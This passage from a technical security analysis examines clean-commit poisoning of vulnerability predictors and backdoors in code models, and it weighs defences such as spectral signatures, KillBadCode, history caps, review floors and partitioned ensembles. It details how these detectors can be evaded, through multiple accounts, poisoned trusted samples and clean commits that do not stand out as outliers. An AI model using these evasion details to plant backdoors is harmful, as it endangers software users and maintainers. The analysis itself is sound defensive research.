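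Finding enough targets may be the hardest part. Only vulnerabilities that the predictor would otherwise flag can serve as targets, and VCCFinder flagged just 53 in its whole test period. If chosen commits hid 10 of those 53, the success rate would be 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 31%. That result would show that the attack can work, but it would be too imprecise to compare two defences that differ by a few percentage points.

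A replay can't show whether the maintainers would have merged the extra commits, or how other developers would have reacted to them. The inserted commits also have to avoid lines that later commits edit, or the rest of the history no longer applies, so they can't touch some of the most frequently edited code.

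## Defences and what they cost

Most published defences against poisoned code search the training data for a trigger, a false label or an example that looks unlike the rest. Clean commits can lack all three, so a detector that works well against backdoors may miss them. Other defences leave the training data unchanged and limit how much past commits can affect a risk score. These are better suited to clean-commit attacks, but they make the predictor less accurate, take up reviewers' time or put some honest contributors at a disadvantage.

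### Looking for unusual examples

Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, looks for poisoned examples in a model's internal descriptions of its training data. The defender first trains a model on the untrusted data and takes its description *R(x)* of each example, which is a list of numbers. For all examples with the same label, the defender subtracts the average description *R̄* and finds the direction *v* along which the examples vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

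$$\tau(x)=\big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as they expect to be poisoned, and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose 100 functions are labelled "safe". Along *v*, 95 of them lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, while the other five, which contain a trigger, lie at 8. The average of all 100 is 0.4, so the five with the trigger each score (8 − 0.4)² ≈ 57.8, and none of the others scores above 2. A defender who expects up to six poisoned functions deletes the nine highest-scoring ones, which include all five with the trigger and four harmless ones.

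*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on models that summarise Python functions. The attack makes the model describe any function with the trigger as one that loads safely from disk. Without a defence, it succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate after cleaning, first with the setting that most earlier studies used and then with the best of 28 settings.

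| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same in every function | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Random variations on a pattern | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The paper says that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, though the attack success rates improve in only five.

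Le and colleagues found the best setting by testing the options against attacks they had built themselves, so a real defender couldn't choose it the same way. One option is the number of directions used besides *v*. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average attack success rate was 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with three or fewer. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. A defender therefore can't tell which setting to use without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Newer models may also be harder to protect. On Qwen2.5-Coder with 1% of the data poisoned, the improved setting still left success rates of 12.5%, 50% and 100% for the three triggers.

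The main difficulty with clean commits is that they may not be outliers. Twenty commits make up 0.0025% of the Linux training set of Nguyen and colleagues, and the directions of greatest variation in a set that large probably reflect ordinary differences such as size or subsystem. A defender who deleted the 30 strangest commits would probably remove some very large or oddly written ones. If the attacker's commits were similar enough to form a visible group, the method might find them, but it would also flag other groups of similar commits, such as those made by a formatting bot.

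### Looking for unnatural code

KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, introduced, relies on the fact that most code is repetitive. It learns from about 2,000 trusted snippets how likely each token is to follow the three before it. A snippet's cross-entropy, a measure of how surprising its tokens are, is

$$H=-\sum_i \log P(x_i\mid x_{i-3},x_{i-2},x_{i-1})$$

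KillBadCode deletes each token in turn, records how far *H* falls, and adds up the falls for each distinct token across the dataset. A trigger that lowers *H* by 0.3 in each of 200 functions totals 60, while an unusual but harmless name that lowers it by 0.8 in each of five functions totals 4. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and deletes every example that contains one.

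Sun, Chen and colleagues compared it with three other detectors on the defect dataset that CodePoisoner also used. They poisoned 1% of the functions with each of five attacks, which gave these averages:

| Detector | How it works | Poisoned functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Splits the internal descriptions into two groups and suspects the smaller | 27% | 26% |
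| Spectral signatures | Looks for outliers among the internal descriptions | 26% | 13% |
| ONION | Looks for surprising tokens in each function separately | 25% | 69% |
| KillBadCode | Looks for surprising tokens across all functions | 100% | 10% |

Activation clustering did no better than chance here, and ONION did worse. KillBadCode found every poisoned example in this test and in the other three tasks. The abstract gives its average false-positive rate as 8.30% over all 20 combinations of task and attack, but the rates in the paper's table average about 6.8%. The highest was 23.43%, on the defect dataset.

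KillBadCode's reported precision of about 90% on that dataset is misleading because it appears to come from a test with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless functions. If 1% of the 21,854 training functions were poisoned, there would be about 219 poisoned functions, and a false-positive rate of 10% would mean deleting about 2,180 harmless ones. Only one in eleven deleted functions would be poisoned. The deletions did little damage in this test, where average accuracy was 61.65% after training on the cleaned data and 61.90% after training on the poisoned data. But deleting a tenth of the harmless examples could matter more for a small project or a rarely changed component.

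Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness*, extended the method under the name DetBadCode to reduce these unnecessary deletions. They added a test of whether a suspicious token *t* appears unusually often under one label:

$$\text{NFR}(t)=\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{clean})}{P(t\mid \text{vulnerable})}$$

DetBadCode also checks whether removing a suspicious token would leave a valid program with the same meaning. For example, a meaningless suffix can be removed from a function name, but the whole name can't. If none of an example's suspicious tokens can be removed, DetBadCode keeps the example. Triggers that a language model had written to fit the surrounding code were harder to detect. DetBadCode found 94% of the functions containing them, but also flagged 23.5% of the harmless functions.

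Clean commits written in ordinary code give these detectors almost no signal, because their tokens are no more surprising than those in other commits and twenty more commits barely affect the label test. If a word appears in 1,000 clean commits and the attacker adds it to 20 more, its NFR rises by about log(1.02) ≈ 0.02. The detectors would only help if the attacker used a rare style as a trigger. KillBadCode also examines only code, so it would miss a pattern in commit messages, authors or dates.

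The trusted snippets can themselves be poisoned. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of that sample, KillBadCode's recall in one test fell from 100% to 0.11%, because the trigger no longer looked surprising. A project that drew its trusted sample from its own recently merged code could easily include that much from an attacker, since 0.5% of 2,000 snippets is only ten. It would be safer to take the sample from elsewhere.

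### Removing the history features

A predictor that ignores a component's past can't give it a lower score for having a clean past. Yim measured what this would cost, though for a different reason. Records of particular people and files don't transfer to other projects, and Yim wanted to know how well a model could do with features that do. The results come from the shuffled twelve-part test, with 585 vulnerability-introducing changes and 7,453 others:

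| Features | Vulnerable changes found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 352 | 62 | 0.602 | 0.850 |
| Without author and reviewer history | 350 | 76 | 0.598 | 0.822 |
| Also without file history | 187 | 9 | 0.320 | 0.954 |
| Only the change's size, revisions and review | 186 | 24 | 0.318 | 0.886 |

Removing only the author and reviewer records barely reduces the model's performance, but it gives little protection because the file records stay. Removing the file records as well nearly halves recall and raises precision, so the model finds fewer vulnerable changes but its warnings are more often right.

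The model with 0.954 precision still uses month-to-month trends from each file's history, such as how much the code has grown, and a contributor can change these with ordinary commits. The model in the last row leaves out both these trends and the text features, so its results don't show how much performance drops when only the trends are removed. The drop is probably small, because a model that kept the trends but not the text features found 187 vulnerable changes with 21 false alarms, almost the same as the last row.

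Removing file history could reduce performance by more or less than these figures. The shuffled test overstates the value of file history because it lets the model learn from future vulnerabilities. But Yim attributes the monthly test's better results to recent history, so removing history might reduce performance more in that test. Yim didn't repeat the feature removal there.

The measured loss in detection makes dropping history hard to justify as a defence against this attack alone. Suppose a share *q* of all vulnerabilities came from attackers who had prepared the component, and that preparation always hid the bug. The model with history would then find 352(1 − *q*) of the 585. It would do worse than the model without history, which finds 187, only if *q* were above 47%. In the Android data, most people who introduced vulnerabilities weren't malicious outsiders, so the real share is probably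 far smaller. A planted vulnerability may do more harm than an accidental one, because someone is waiting to use it, but it would have to do far more harm to change the conclusion.

A team could lose fewer detections by running two models, one with history and one without, and sending a change to a security reviewer if either flags it. Yim's design already allows a team to combine several models with logical rules. On the figures above, the pair would find at least 352 vulnerable changes and raise at most 62 + 24 = 86 false alarms, for a precision of at least 80%. Improving a file's record could still hide a bug from the model with history, but the other model's 186 detections would remain.

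Neither option stops poisoning through retraining, since the clean commits are still training examples. Removing history may make such poisoning easier, because fewer features are left to distinguish the clean commits from the later commit. Yim also tried a model with five features: the number of added lines, two measures of revisions during review, the time until merging and the weekday. A contributor chooses how many lines to add and how often to revise a commit, and has some influence over the time until merging and the weekday.

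### Limiting what clean commits are worth

A team that wants to keep history features can limit how much credit those features give for clean commits. In the earlier example, a file had 30 clean changes and 12 that introduced vulnerabilities, so its record in Yim's formula was 30 − 3 × 12 = −6. One contributor's 18 clean commits raised it to +12.

The program could count at most five clean commits per contributor for each file. If the original 30 came from enough different people, they would still count in full, but the attacker's 18 would count as only five and raise the record to −1. With a second account, the attacker could raise it to +4. The attack would then depend on the number of believable accounts, which are harder to produce than commits because each needs its own history of useful work.

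Among honest contributors, sole maintainers lose most from this cap. If one person had made all 30 clean changes, the changes would count as five and the file's record would be 5 − 36 = −31. The predictor would then flag changes to that file more often, although nothing is wrong with them. Most open-source packages have only one or two active maintainers, so a fixed cap would affect many honest projects. A yearly cap would penalise these projects less, but an attacker could also wait for the next year.

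The same cap can apply to training examples. In the earlier decision-tree leaf, 6 of 20 commits had introduced a vulnerability, and adding 11 clean commits was enough to bring the score below a 20% threshold. If only five commits per contributor count, one account can lower the score to 6/25 = 24% and two can lower it to exactly 20%, so an attacker needs three accounts to get below the threshold.

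#### Letting old commits count for less

Yim suggests using sliding windows or weighted averages for author and reviewer records, because people gain experience or fall behind on security. The obvious version of this can help an attacker, even though it might be expected to make the attacker's preparation lose its effect over time.

Suppose each change loses half its weight every year, and the file's 42 old changes are all two years old. They keep a quarter of their weight, so the old record shrinks from −6 to −1.5. Eighteen new clean commits at full weight then raise it to +16.5, compared with +12 without decay. If the attacker waits a year, the record halves but is still +8.25. Decay shrinks the clean commits and the old vulnerabilities at the same rate, so it never changes the record's sign by itself.

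Delayed discovery makes this worse. A vulnerability in Android is typically found 1,100 days after the change that introduced it. If the program dates the penalty from that change, only an eighth of its weight remains by then, so the penalty is about −0.4 instead of −3 and a single new clean commit more than cancels it. A one-year sliding window would be even worse, because the change would leave the window before anyone knew it was bad. The program should therefore count the penalty from the day of discovery.

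Another version lets clean commits lose weight with age but keeps old vulnerabilities at full weight. The file's record is then 7.5 − 36 = −28.5 before the attack and −10.5 after it. But this also penalizes honest maintainers. To balance 12 old vulnerabilities, they would need to make 18 clean commits to the file every year, because 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36. A thoroughly repaired file that no longer needs changes would look more dangerous each year.

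Caps and decay apply only to features that lower the predicted risk as clean commits accumulate. If a predictor treats past changes as a warning sign, extra commits already make the attacker's code look riskier, and a cap on them would weaken that effect.

### A minimum level of review

A project can also require a security review for some components, whatever the risk score. This defence doesn't rely on any signal from the commits, so an attacker can't weaken the rule itself by submitting clean commits beforehand.

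Suppose a sensitive directory receives 40 changes a month, and a security reviewer needs half an hour for each and notices half of all planted bugs. Reviewing every change takes 20 hours a month and gives a planted bug a 50% chance of being caught. Reviewing a random quarter takes five hours and gives it a 12.5% chance. If the predictor's score alone decided which changes were reviewed, a change with a low enough score would get no security review at all. Mandatory review also delays honest contributors, such as a newcomer whose spelling correction has to wait for a specialist. Reviewing twenty of an attacker's clean commits would take up ten hours of the specialists' time.

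Choosing the components is difficult. In the first year of Android's security bulletins, a minimum level of review for five projects would have covered 68% of the known vulnerabilities fixed in the system layer. One of those projects, `frameworks/av`, accounted for 47%. In the kernel, the top ten areas accounted for only 51%. These figures partly reflect where the Android teams were testing, since they concentrated on media code at first and turned more to the kernel later. An attacker who knows which components were chosen can also target a different one.

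The minimum check can be automated. Yim's framework can trigger extra security tests, such as fuzzing, instead of a review, so a false alarm wastes mostly computing time. A team could run these tests on every change to a sensitive component and have its specialists review only the changes that fail. However, fuzzing won't find every kind of flaw, and some Android vulnerabilities appear only on particular devices.

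The choice of reviewers can bring the weakness back. For projects without a security team, Yim suggests building a pool of trusted reviewers from people who have approved many changes and missed few vulnerabilities. Approving an attacker's harmless commits helps a person qualify, even if they hardly read them. Projects using this method should test candidates on changes with known vulnerabilities as well as count their approvals.

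### Training separate models on parts of the data

If one model learns from all the commits, a few poisoned ones can affect every prediction. A team can instead divide the training data into separate groups, train one model on each and combine their predictions by vote, so that each commit influences only one vote.

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising the poison. Suppose an odd number of models vote on a change, *a* of them to flag it and *b* to let it pass, with *a* greater than *b*. To reverse the decision, an attacker has to change at least

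$$r=\frac{a-b+1}{2}$$

votes. With 51 models and a vote of 40 to 11, that is 15. If the team assigns commits to groups at random, 14 poisoned commits can't reverse the decision, however cleverly the attacker writes them. Twenty commits could reach up to 20 models, so the guarantee wouldn't cover them, although one clean commit in each group would probably have little effect.

Grouping by contributor suits this attack much better. All commits from one account go to the same model, so an account can change only one vote, however many commits it makes. The attacker in the example would need at least 15 accounts in different groups. The grouping has to use verified logins, because Git lets anyone write any author name into a commit.

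A random forest like Yim's doesn't give this protection, although its trees also vote. Each tree normally draws its sample from the whole dataset, so any one commit appears in about 63% of the trees.

History features undermine the guarantee in both versions. If clean commits improve a file's record, all 51 models receive the better record when they score the later change. The new record also appears in the stored features of other people's commits to that file, and those commits belong to other groups. If `git blame` attributes an old bug to one of the attacker's commits, another contributor's commit may lose its correct label. To keep the guarantee strictly true, a team would have to use only features of the change itself and labels that the attacker's commits can't affect.

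The guarantee also costs a lot of data, because vulnerability-introducing commits are rare:

| Training data | Known vulnerability-introducing commits | Average per model with 5 models | Average per model with 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yim's Android data | 585 | 117 | 11 |
| VCCFinder | 640 | 128 | 13 |
| Linux, Nguyen and colleagues | 3,461 | 692 | 68 |

Eleven examples are too few for a model to learn much about vulnerabilities. With five models, each would have more examples, but three changed votes would reverse even a unanimous decision.

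Grouping by contributor also makes the groups uneven. In a project with one main developer, a single model would get most of the data. If only one person writes the Bluetooth code, only one model is trained on it. That person's harmless changes could then raise more false alarms, because most of the models voting on them would have been trained without any Bluetooth code.

The guarantee covers only whether poisoning can reverse a vote, not whether the vote was correct to begin with. If the models would have missed a bug even without poisoning, dividing the data makes that mistake harder to change.

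### Unusual behaviour in a repository

Another approach, used by the model from Ganz and colleagues, is to look for suspicious people instead of suspicious code. The model reportedly detected 15 of 19 attacks with about 11% false alarms, but with so few attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 57% to 92%.

The false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the 11% false alarm rate applied to each commit, and a project received 500 commits a month and one attack every five years. It would get 55 false alarms a month, or about 3,300 between attacks. At a detection rate of 79%, it would get roughly 4,200 false alarms for every attack found. Yim's model flagged about seven harmless changes a month in its monthly test. A team could use unusual behaviour to decide which changes to read first, but an alarm alone wouldn't justify accusing a contributor.

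These figures also come from real attacks, some of which may have involved stolen accounts or hurried changes. A patient attacker would be harder to spot. The clearest sign would be a run of harmless commits to one component, followed by a riskier change there, but good volunteers usually start the same way. Suppose that in a large project 50 honest newcomers follow this pattern each year, and one attacker does so every ten years. A detector that recognised the pattern perfectly would still flag 500 honest people for each attacker.

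Measuring how much a contributor's past work affects the score of their new change may be more practical. The program would calculate the file's record twice, once with all commits and once without those by the author of the change. In the earlier example, the record is +12 with the attacker's commits and −6 without them. The change would go to a reviewer if using the lower record pushed its score above the threshold.

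This check is only a suggestion and would need testing on a real commit history. It doesn't require anyone to guess the contributor's motives, and an honest developer who has just refactored a directory would lose only the time that one extra review takes. For features that come from counts, the check would take almost no computation. For the retraining route, it would require training another model without that contributor's commits, which would be practical only for a few sensitive changes. An attacker could evade the check by preparing the component with one account and submitting the bug from another, although the second account would have to earn the reviewers' trust by itself.
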